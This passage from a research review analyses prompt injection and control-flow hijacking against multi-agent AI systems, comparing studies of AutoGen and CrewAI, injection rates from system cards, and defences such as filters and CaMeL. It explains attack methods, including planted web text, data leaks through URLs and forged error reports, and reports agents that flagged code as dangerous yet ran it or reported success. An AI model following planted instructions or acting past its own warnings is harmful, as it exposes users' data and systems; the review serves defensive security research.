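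Dropping this request leaves refusal rates of 51.7% on AutoGen and 30.0% on CrewAI. Also counting Grok 2's two fabrications as refusals raises CrewAI's rate to 33.3%. These corrections narrow the gap only to about 18 points, so the scoring errors do not explain it.

Two other features of the test affect what the rates mean. The database tools used parameterised queries, which treat an input purely as data, so the SQL injection should not have worked. In the four cases counted as successes, the agent probably attempted the attack and got nothing. The address in the internal server attack contained brackets, which security writers use to stop people opening a dangerous link by accident. In one AutoGen refusal that Nguyen and Husain reproduce, the orchestrator pointed to the brackets as a possible sign of a security concern. A real attacker would have used a normal address. Both frameworks received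 the same address, so the brackets may have raised refusals on both without favouring either.

### Does the architecture explain the gap?

Nguyen and Husain offer three reasons why AutoGen did better. Agents hand off work by calling a tool, and they see each handoff as a checkpoint where the model can reconsider. The agent that takes over also receives the whole conversation, so it can recognise an attack that a manager's summary might have hidden. Finally, an attacker may have to persuade several agents in turn, rather than just CrewAI's manager.

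The idea about shared history is plausible, because a specialist that reads the user's original message has more information than one that receives a cleaned-up instruction from its manager. The checkpoint idea is weaker, because CrewAI's manager also delegates by calling a tool and must therefore decide whether to pass the request on. Nguyen and Husain cite complaints that CrewAI's coworkers do not reliably receive earlier results and that its managers coordinate them badly. Those faults would tend to make attacks fail, which would raise CrewAI's refusal rate under Nguyen and Husain's scoring.

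Some of the results also don't fit any of the three explanations. Two of the prompts instructed the orchestrator to answer without involving any other agent. These prompts produced three of the 14 differences, even though there was no handoff to act as a checkpoint and no second agent to read the history.

The wording of the attacks is a simpler candidate. Nguyen and Husain adapted the prompts to each framework's vocabulary, and only two of the 13 were the same in both. Several of the differences went beyond vocabulary:

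- To extract a specialist's instructions, the CrewAI version ordered the orchestrator to delegate the request and return the answer unchanged. The AutoGen version just asked for the information.
- One prompt asked for the orchestrator's own tools in CrewAI but for a specialist's tools in AutoGen.
- The planted text directed the agent to an outside website in CrewAI and to an address on the local machine in AutoGen.

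Twelve of the 14 differences between the frameworks involve prompts that were not identical. Only the attack on the internal server and the request for a student's record used the same prompt on both frameworks, and in both cases only Nova Pro behaved differently. The student record request was legitimate, so only one identically worded attack had different outcomes, and a single run on each framework is not enough to support a general claim about architecture.

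This does not prove Unit 42's claim that the framework is unimportant. Unit 42 also tailored its attacks to each framework, and without rates it could not have detected a difference of 20 points. Its claim is well supported for flaws in tools and permissions, but neither study isolates the framework's effect on whether a model complies with an attack.

### What other comparisons found

A larger test of both frameworks suggests the opposite. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran 300 attacks in five fields, including finance and healthcare, on three kinds of AutoGen team and two kinds of CrewAI team. They gave each combination of model and team a safety score, where higher is safer. GPT-4o, the only model that both studies tested, scored 41.7 with CrewAI's central manager and 34.0 with AutoGen's Swarm. These two team structures are close to the ones that Nguyen and Husain compared.

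The seven models that ran on both frameworks averaged 37.1 with CrewAI's central manager and 25.9 with Swarm. Much of that gap comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 76.9 on CrewAI and 15.2 on Swarm. Without it, the averages are 30.5 and 27.7. CrewAI's manager and Magentic-One, AutoGen's own centralised team, both average about 31 without Llama. One model can therefore dominate a comparison of frameworks, much as Grok 2 did for Nguyen and Husain.

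Kavathekar and colleagues also point to architecture, suggesting that CrewAI is safer because it assigns tasks to agents at the start. Nguyen and Husain's explanation is nearly the reverse, since they praise AutoGen for letting agents decide on handoffs as they go. Each explanation fits its own study's results, but neither team tested its explanation separately.

The choice of team within AutoGen seems to matter at least as much as the choice of framework. In Kavathekar and colleagues' test, indirect prompt injection succeeded against GPT-4o in 8% of cases with Magentic-One, 38% with Swarm and 50% with a round-robin team. Magentic-One's agents went along with the attack but failed to complete it in 90% of cases, so its low figure did not come from refusals.

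Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, tested GPT-4o agents on four sets of harmful tasks and found that even teams of the same type can differ widely in how many they complete. On RedCode, which involves running harmful code, three centralised systems completed 83.7%, 69.8% and 52.8% of the tasks. The systems differed in details such as whether the orchestrator planned before delegating, how small the delegated steps were, and where the plan appeared in the model's input.

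Their results also give some support to the idea about shared history, but only in some settings. On SafeArena, a set of harmful web tasks, Magentic-One's browsing agent received isolated instructions, such as to open a site or press a button, and the system completed 33.6% of the tasks. Swarm's agents had the full context and completed 15.9%, often starting the task before refusing. But on Agent Security Bench, which adds hostile instructions to a user's request and so is closer to Nguyen and Husain's attacks, Swarm completed 99.0% and Magentic-One 92.5%. Swarm completed a smaller share than Magentic-One on two of the four sets and a larger share on the other two.

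Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, came closest to testing the explanations one at a time. In systems running on GPT-4o, they changed the agents' roles, lines of communication, or view of each other's work, while keeping the tasks and grading the same. Users asked outright for harmful tasks, and the researchers counted how many the agents completed.

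| Lines of communication | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Everything through an orchestrator | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| A fixed chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Agents talking directly to each other | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The browser results seem to support Nguyen and Husain's argument, but the coding and desktop results do not. On browser tasks, agents that each saw the whole task refused more often than specialists that received one small step at a time from an orchestrator. They also completed fewer of the harmless tasks, 81.0% compared with 97.6% under the orchestrator. On coding and desktop tasks, the orchestrator was the safest of the three multi-agent designs.

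Giving agents access to the full shared history rarely helped. Hagag and colleagues tried it in six combinations of task and communication pattern. It consistently reduced harm in one, increased it in two and had no clear effect in three. The tests used requests for misuse from a dishonest user, so the results may not apply to injected instructions.

The model mattered more than any of these choices. GPT-5.4, a newer model, completed none of the coding tasks. It completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks, however the researchers divided the roles. If a gap between frameworks depended on weak refusals in 2024 and 2025 models, it could be much smaller with newer models. However, strong models were still more vulnerable in some of the desktop setups.

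### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Nguyen and Husain changed the framework, the coordination pattern, the amount of shared history and the wording of most attacks all at once. A better experiment would change them one at a time and keep the models, tools and agent instructions the same throughout.

Researchers could isolate the framework's effect by building the same hub-and-spoke system in both AutoGen and CrewAI. This pattern is easier to match than Swarm, which Kavathekar and colleagues note has no equivalent in CrewAI. Any remaining difference would come from the frameworks themselves, for example from the standard text they add to prompts. *MESA* (2026) describes a similar portability test that rebuilds one workflow in a second orchestration framework.

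Researchers could test the other two factors using only AutoGen. They could restrict Swarm's handoff lists so that specialists can return control only to the orchestrator, then compare this with a version in which specialists can pass work to each other. Separately, they could give the receiving agent either the full conversation or a short task description. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of comparison, which lets researchers vary communication and memory while holding the attack and scenario constant. The tool runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, so it could help test the coordination pattern but not the difference between AutoGen and CrewAI.

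Every version would need the same attacks, in neutral wording that avoids both frameworks' terms. Running each framework's original prompts on the other, where they still make sense, would show how much the wording had affected the results. Graders would work from the tool-call logs and record refusals, stalls, blocked calls and fabrications separately. About 80 independent attacks per version, each a different scenario, would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 52% against 31% at the usual 5% significance level.

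If Nguyen and Husain are right, AutoGen agents should refuse more often when given direct handoffs or a fuller history, and the gap between AutoGen and CrewAI should shrink once both use the same pattern. If Unit 42 is right, neither change should matter nearly as much as repairing the tools. To test this, researchers could add the missing permission check to both versions, then compare the change in the number of leaked records with the difference between the two frameworks.

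## Prompt injection against agents with tools

Almost every attack on the AutoGen and CrewAI applications depended on a model treating an attacker's words as an instruction. A language model receives commands and data in one sequence, unlike a parameterised database query, which keeps them apart.

Model makers try to defend against prompt injection by marking each message with its source and training the model to rank the sources, usually with the developer above the user and the user above anything a tool returns. This training makes the model strongly inclined to follow the ranking, but unusual or persuasive wording can override it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as saying that models "sometimes struggle to differentiate" a user's instructions from commands planted in retrieved data.

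Users often want an agent to follow instructions in the content it reads, such as the installation steps in a program's manual or a list of chores in an email, so telling the model to ignore all such instructions would not solve the problem. AgentDyn, one of the benchmarks used in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties. The agent has to judge whether the user would want it to follow a particular instruction, and an attacker can write an instruction that looks like one the user would want followed.

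### From entry to tool call

In a direct injection against Unit 42's investment assistant, a dishonest customer types a hostile instruction, which may contradict the developer's standing instructions or be worded as a replacement for them. The orchestrator's model receives it after those standing instructions. If the model follows it, the orchestrator passes the work to the stock agent. The stock agent's model receives the work as a request from another agent and writes a tool call, perhaps to the portfolio database. The framework checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, but not who wanted the call or why, and then runs it.

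In an indirect injection, the customer is honest and asks for news about agriculture. The attacker has already put a paragraph of hostile instructions on a web page that the search tool is likely to find. The page reader fetches the page, and the news agent's model receives the article and the hostile paragraph as one tool result. Up to this point, every component has worked as the developer intended. The attack succeeds if the model follows the hostile instructions in its next tool call, which the framework runs with the assistant's permissions. The agent can then go back to summarising the article, so the customer gets a normal answer and has no reason to suspect an attack.

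The attacker who planted the page has to guess which tools the agent has and may never find out what it did, whereas a dishonest customer can read each reply and try again. In a multi-agent system, the attacker can also disguise planted text as an error report and redirect the orchestrator.

Unit 42 found that a loosely worded prompt can make injection unnecessary. Suppose the orchestrator's instructions tell it to help customers and pass on their messages, and a customer politely asks which agents it works with and what each can do. The model can answer without breaking any of its instructions. A filter that searches for hostile text would find none, and training a model to put the developer first would not help, because the request doesn't conflict with anything the developer wrote. The developer has to set narrower limits, preferably in the tools' permissions.

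### What the attacker wants

Many attacks try to extract an agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools, as seven of Nguyen and Husain's 13 prompts did. The descriptions give the tools' names, the inputs they accept and sometimes the limits that the developer left to the model's discretion. These details are especially useful to someone planning an indirect attack, who would otherwise have to guess them. It is safest for developers to assume that the instructions and descriptions will leak, and to keep passwords and keys out of them.

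Other attacks get the agent to use a tool for the attacker, for example to send an email or make a payment. The damage depends on what the tool can do. An agent that can only read share prices is of little use for theft, even if it readily follows planted instructions.

An attacker may also try to steal private data, which an agent can leak even without a tool meant for sending it. To open a web page, an agent sends a request to an address that the model wrote. If the model includes private text in that address, whoever runs the website can read it in the server logs. The request looks like routine browsing in the agent's own logs. Restricting the page reader to addresses supplied by the user or the search tool greatly reduces how much data can leak this way, because the model can no longer make up an address.

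EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that an indirect injection could leak data from a widely used product. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, the attack needed no action by the user. Training staff not to click on suspicious links would therefore not have prevented it.

### How researchers began to measure it

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in 2023 and demonstrated the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Their demonstrations did not show how often the attack worked.

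*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of prompt injection, with 1,054 cases covering 17 tools for users and 62 that an attacker might want to call. An agent running on GPT-4 carried out the attack in 24% of cases, and stronger wording in the attack nearly doubled that figure. Each case gave the model a prepared tool result and examined what it did next, so the agent never worked through a whole task.

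*AgentDojo* (2024) tests agents in a simulated environment with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo works. The environment covers office work, banking, travel and a messaging service. Each security case pairs a normal task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The hostile text is placed where untrusted text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. After the run, a fixed program checks the outcome, such as whether the agent transferred money or sent an email.

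AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, to check whether the agent can achieve it. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations of task and attack. But the AgentDojo paper described its original attacks and defences as relatively simple, and suggested limiting the length and format of injections to better represent realistic attackers.

### Current rates

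Companies now publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The rates are hard to compare because the attackers, the settings and the number of tries differ.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect injection. In the first, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. The second used 1,810 attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use, selected from competitions that the security firm Gray Swan ran earlier in 2026, and estimated the success rate for 15 attempts per scenario. 鲍's Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives GPT-Red results for the two cheaper GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna.

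The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its figures from the system card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. VentureBeat covered the May card for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and the February card for Opus 4.6. The figure for Google comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

| Model | Attacks and setting | Counted over | Success rate |
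|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, OpenAI's agent tests | One attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-Red, OpenAI's agent tests | One attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-Red, OpenAI's agent tests | One attempt | 4.20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks, safeguards on | 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
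| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser agent test | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser agent test, safeguards off | One attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser agent test, safeguards on | One attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition, three settings | One attempt | 8.5% |
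| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition, three settings | One attempt | 0.5% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026; Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Gemini 2.5 Pro is older still. The table therefore shows roughly what recent models can do, but it does not rank the models on sale today.

Astra failed on 0.21% of GPT-Red's attacks and Luna on 4.20%, about twenty times as many if both faced the same test. A developer who chooses Luna to save money should not expect the protection reported for Astra. Newer models don't always do better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a failure rate of 2.94% for the older GPT-5.6 Luna in August, lower than its successor's, although OpenAI may have made the test harder in between. TechRepublic notes that these percentages describe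 attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

Opus 5 has the strongest result in the table, with no successful attacks in 129 independent scenarios. By the method used earlier, that rules out a success rate above about 2.3%, though the calculation also assumes that the scenarios resemble what real attackers would try. The test used Anthropic's own browser software, and the rows for Opus 4.8 show how much the safeguards around the model can contribute. An AutoGen or CrewAI application that calls the same model gets its trained resistance but may have none of those safeguards.

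Resistance to prompt injection depends on the setting as well as the model. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but on a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

### How the attacker changes the number

In the public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool calling, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful while hiding it from the user. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, including some against every model.

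Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, at 0.5%. But The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack worked against the same model 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Both results can be accurate, because the competition's average includes every participant's failed experiments, while the benchmark used only strong attacks. The benchmark is more relevant to a company worried about skilled attackers.

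The repeated attempts also suggest that injections succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, not far from the measured 33.6%. At least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, well above the measured 63%. Developers can find the weak scenarios and remove the tools or permissions that make them dangerous.

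OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary even more. Sol failed on 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. OpenAI also gave it a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board, where planted messages encouraged agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read and used the board in 27% of runs but followed none of the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to bring out the behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often Sol would do this in normal use. Sol's two results do show that a model can resist most attacks in one test and still have a serious weakness elsewhere.

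### Why fixed attack sets flatter a defence

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that a tester runs unchanged against every defence. Developers can easily rerun it to compare versions, but it can only include attacks that someone has already thought of. If a developer adjusts a defence until it blocks every attack on the list, it may still block few others.

An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries an attack, observes how the agent responds, and changes the attack until it works or time runs out. The title of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) refers to the fact that the defender has to commit to a design before the attacker works around it. The paper tested twelve published defences with attacks designed for each. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time in these tests. They included protective prompts,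 filters and specially trained models, so the failures were not limited to one technique.

The competition's organisers released 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, a family of openly available models, but hadn't transferred to any closed model. A tester who used only those attacks would give every closed model a perfect score, even though contestants had beaten all of those models with other attacks. Old attacks are still useful in testing, because the organisers also identified strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several families of models.

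One objection is that researchers' adaptive attacks are unrealistically strong, because someone who plants a malicious web page usually cannot watch the victim's agent respond or make thousands of attempts against the same person. This is a fair reason not to treat a 90% success rate in the laboratory as a forecast. The objection is weaker for popular products, because an attacker can buy the same assistant, practise on it in private, and publish only the attack that works.

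Model developers have since built their own adaptive attackers. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red works towards a goal by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models score so well that the tests no longer reveal differences between them. The organisers of the public competition plan to repeat it every quarter for a similar reason.

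GPT-Red is still a limited test because OpenAI also uses it to train the models, which could learn to resist GPT-Red's attacks specifically. For its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get harmful answers from a model), OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker that it had kept out of training. OpenAI's section on prompt injection describes no such split for GPT-Red. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of succeeding against Astra, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 3% of the time. The estimate from Gray Swan's attacks was 8.5%, even with safeguards on. The two tests used different scenarios, but the comparison suggests that outside attackers found weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

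The Gray Swan test replayed a fixed set of attacks from earlier competitions, so its 8.5% figure doesn't cover attacks that a skilled person might develop after studying Astra. The same may be true of the 2.0% figure for Opus 5. Comparing the two models on these figures would also require testing both with the same attacks and safeguards.

### Hardened prompts

The easiest defence is to change the prompt. A developer can tell the agent to refuse requests outside its job, put markers around text from tools, or repeat the user's request after each tool result so that it comes last in the model's input.

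*AgentDojo* tests markers and repetition on GPT-4o. The strongest attack succeeded in about 58% of cases with no defence, 42% with markers and 28% with repetition. Neither defence reduced performance on normal tasks, and repetition raised the share completed from 69% to about 85%, presumably because it also reminded the agent of its task.

The weakness of this approach is that the defence is text in the same sequence as the attack. An attacker who knows or guesses the rule can word the attack to avoid it, and a model that misinterprets the attack may misinterpret the rule too. The protection is still worth having because it takes almost no effort to add, and stricter prompts are the natural remedy for the loosely worded ones that Unit 42 describes.

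### Content filters and action checks

A content filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks text for hostile instructions before the agent reads it. In the same AgentDojo test, a filter reduced the attack success rate from about 58% to 8%, far more than either change to the prompt. It also cut performance on normal tasks from 69% to about 41%, because it flagged harmless text as attacks and blocked emails the agent needed to read.

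More recent safeguards work better in at least some settings. In Anthropic's browser agent, safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt. They helped much less for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where the 200-attempt success rate fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. These figures cover the whole set of safeguards, so they don't show what a filter would achieve alone.

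Like the agents they protect, filters have to identify attacks from their wording, so attackers can rephrase an attack until it passes the filter. Filters can also miss an ordinary request that exploits a loose prompt, because it contains nothing suspicious.

*StepGuard* places a guard model just before each tool runs. The researchers measured both attack success and performance on normal tasks. The guard can check what the agent is about to do, so a payment to an unknown account is suspicious whatever text led to it. Data hidden in a web address is harder to catch this way because the call closely resembles legitimate browsing. The guard would also have to track which private information the agent had read and detect any of it in the address, even if it was encoded.

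### Trained resistance

Model developers can also train the model itself to reject planted instructions. OpenAI runs GPT-Red against a model during training and rewards the model for resisting while still completing the user's task. The failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. Astra is also more capable and differs in other ways, so this training may not account for the entire improvement. Google likewise credits training on adversarial data with significantly improving Gemini 2.5's resistance.

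An earlier OpenAI experiment shows the drawbacks more clearly because it compared one model, GPT-5 Mini, before and after training it to follow the more authoritative source when instructions conflict. The model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system instructions and the user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between the developer and the user. Its performance didn't change on difficult science questions and rose slightly on competition mathematics. But the training apparently made the model somewhat less pleasant to use, since its win rate in ordinary chat against the older model o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

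A model can also become too suspicious. 鲍 reports that in OpenAI's tests, the newer GPT-6 models sometimes mistook restrictions they were supposed to respect, such as denied access, for prompt injections. Training meant to keep a model within its scope could therefore lead it to exceed that scope if it dismisses a real restriction as an attack.

The strongest objection to trained resistance is that nobody can prove how far it extends. A low failure rate shows that the model resists attacks similar to those in the test, and attackers have good reason to try different ones. For an agent that reads millions of pages, even a 0.21% failure rate could produce many successful attacks. Anthropic called injection "far from a solved problem" when it introduced Opus 4.5, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem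 one solves and moves on from.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A developer can design the system so that untrusted text cannot affect what the agent does, instead of making the model better at recognising attacks. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL, which divides the work between two models and an ordinary program.

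Suppose a user asks an assistant to find an article about farm shares, summarise it and email the summary to their accountant. A planning model reads the request but never sees the article. It writes a short program that searches for the article, fetches it, has a second model summarise it, looks up the accountant's address in the user's contacts and sends the email. The second model reads the article but has no tools. The program runs in software that records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks those records against a security policy before every tool call.

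If the article contains a planted instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger, the second model may well try to follow it. But that model can only return text for the summary. It can't add a step to the program or change the recipient, because the planning model fixed both before the article was opened. The protection therefore doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It also used almost three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. These drawbacks could be acceptable for an assistant with access to a bank account, but probably not for one that only looks up recipes.

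The guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, but not the truth of what the agent writes. A malicious article could still make the summary misleading, and the accountant might act on it. Someone also has to write the security policies. Policies that are too loose permit harmful actions, while overly strict ones trigger so many approval requests that the user starts agreeing without reading them.

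The most serious limitation is in tasks where the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. If a user says "deal with the requests in this email", the email has to influence the plan, and a design that prevents this will fail at the task. The helpful third-party instructions in AgentDyn pose the same difficulty. Developers choose multi-agent frameworks partly because the agents can change course as results arrive, and a strict separation would remove some of that flexibility. A developer can compromise by fixing the plan for payments, messages and other consequential actions, while letting retrieved text guide which pages the agent reads next. The agent could still waste time on a malicious page, and to prevent data leaks, the page reader would need its own limits on which addresses it can request.

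## Hijacking the flow of control between agents

CaMeL fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. In most multi-agent systems, the orchestrator instead reads each agent's report and then decides which agent should act next, so text that gets into a report can change the course of the run. Triedman and colleagues call an attack on this decision control-flow hijacking, and they used it to get multi-agent systems to run an attacker's program.

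### How a false report diverts a task

Agents send each other content, such as the text of a file the user asked about, and status reports on whether a step worked, what went wrong and what remains to be done. When a report describes a failure, the orchestrator looks for another way to finish the task, which is how these systems cope with broken links and missing files. But content and status reports both arrive as text, and a file can contain text that looks like a status report.

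Suppose a user asks what is in a file, and the orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent. The file contains malicious text that imitates an error report and makes running code look like the next step. The file-reading agent returns the text, as it should. The orchestrator's model treats it as a real report about the task and passes the job to an agent that runs code, which receives what looks like a routine assignment.

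Triedman and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (A, C). A is the set of agents, A1 to An, and C is the set of connections, where c(i, j) links agent i to agent j. An action trace lists the agents' actions in order, with the output of each step shaping the next. If O is the orchestrator, F the file reader, X the code-running agent, d a harmless file and d′ a hostile one, the two traces look like this:

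- Harmless: O assigns → F reads d → O answers
- Diverted: O assigns → F reads d′ → O reassigns → X runs the attacker's code

The input d′ hijacks the control flow if, after the system processes it, every remaining step in the trace is one the attacker chose. The hijacked trace is identical to the normal one until the system reads the file, so checking the user's request cannot distinguish them.

Attackers may have goals other than running code. In *Kaer* (2026), tests of how orchestrators revise their plans include false reports that the task is already complete, that a necessary agent is unreliable, or that only one agent may read a resource. Such attacks can make a system skip a check without calling a dangerous tool.

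### The experiment

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks. They ran AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent (Magentic-One, selector and round-robin), CrewAI with its default orchestrator, and MetaGPT with its Data Interpreter. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though the Gemini models did not work with CrewAI. Newer models have since replaced all four.

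In the main test, a user asked the system to open a web page, which led it to a second hostile file and then to the attacker's program. The researchers used three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of system and model. They altered the code-running agent to stop and leave a unique marker instead of running the program. An outside server also listened for connections, in case the program ran some other way.

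| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean of cells | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% | 58% |
| AutoGen, selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% | 64% |
| AutoGen, round-robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% | 58% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% | 45% |

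The paper's headline range of 45% to 64% comes from the averages in the last column, which do not match the cells for AutoGen. Those averages were probably swapped with the ones for a second attack, in which the hostile file was already on the user's device. The AutoGen cells for the second attack average 58%, 64% and 58%, which are the figures reported for the web attack, but the averages reported for the second attack are 67%, 70% and 77%. If the cells are right and the averages were swapped, the web attack succeeded more often than the headline range indicates.

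Three older prompt injection templates succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs on the four systems where the researchers tried them. GPT-4o refused 72% of direct requests for the same malicious action and completed none, but the web attack succeeded against it in 58% to 90% of runs. The Gemini models never refused and completed about 40% of the direct requests, so their safety training gave little protection even without the attack.

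The attack sometimes succeeded about as often as ordinary tasks did. Systems running on Gemini 1.5 Pro opened a harmless web page successfully 86% of the time, and the web attack succeeded in 88% of runs with the same model on Magentic-One. A simpler delivery method, which put the false report and the program on one page, lowered AutoGen's average success rates to between 19% and 22%.

On CrewAI, the researchers also tried to steal personal data, which takes more steps. They paired a GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini orchestrator with subordinate agents running on either model, and delivered the attack through a local file or a web page. In all four comparisons, the theft succeeded more often with the stronger orchestrator, GPT-4o. With GPT-4o mini subordinates and a local file, for example, the success rate was 42% under a GPT-4o mini orchestrator and 65% under GPT-4o. If a model accepts the false report,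 being better at complicated tasks also makes it better at completing the attack.

### Why safe agents did not make a safe system

In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, adding a comment that the code was dangerous and should not be run, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the agent to run the program. In another CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and tried to find a safer method, then ran it anyway.

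Triedman and colleagues do not say how often this happened, but it happened in each case because no agent could veto the action. The rest of the system treated a refusal like any other failed step and tried something else. The software did not check the places where the agents wrote their warnings. A developer could make refusals binding by having the framework stop the run, or ask the user, whenever an agent marks a task as unsafe. This would help only when an agent objects, and an attacker could use it to halt a run by planting something that looks dangerous.

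Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured how often a warning gets lost in current products. They planted forged records in a store of files and gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each forgery was detectable because it predated the record it was supposed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The test counted how often the system adopted the false fact, so it did not directly measure whether the system would run code.

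When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it pointed out the missing reference in all 180 runs and accepted the false fact in one. When it delegated the reading to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 reports, and Opus accepted the false fact in 75 runs. Haiku working alone accepted it in 136, so Opus corrected some of the errors.

Opus accepted the false fact in 21 of the 96 runs where the report included a warning about the problem (22%), compared with 54 of the 84 where it did not (64%). The researchers did not control which reports included the warning, and they found no such link with a simpler forgery, so lost warnings probably explain only part of the errors. Delegation itself did not cause the errors, since the system accepted the false fact in none of 180 runs when the subordinate agent also ran on Opus 5.

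### Is the attack specific to multi-agent systems?

Triedman and colleagues argue that control-flow hijacking is a new threat, distinct from indirect prompt injection, because it succeeded where older injections failed. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the older templates were written for other targets, while the false reports used in control-flow hijacking were designed for systems that retry after errors. Both attacks also rely on planted text that a model acts on. Whatever the attack is called, the results show that disguising this text as a report was far more effective against these models than using the older templates.

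The name "control-flow hijacking" also doesn't fully fit the round-robin results. The order of turns in a round-robin team is fixed, so the code-running agent gets its turn whatever a report contains. The web attack still succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs. In the successful runs, it must have changed what that agent did with its turn.

The study also doesn't test a single agent with all the same tools on the same hostile page. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, recommends this kind of comparison. If the failure persists without interaction between agents, it comes from a weakness that a single agent already has.

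*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) used a related attack on CrewAI to compare a single agent with a crew of seven that had the same tools. The user asked the system to buy a product and to look online for known fixes if anything went wrong. The checkout failed, and the attacker had planted a forum post with a false fix that would send the user's login session to the attacker's site. Each figure covers 36 runs, a third with stricter prompts and a third with CrewAI's reasoning mode on.

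| Model | One agent | Seven agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |
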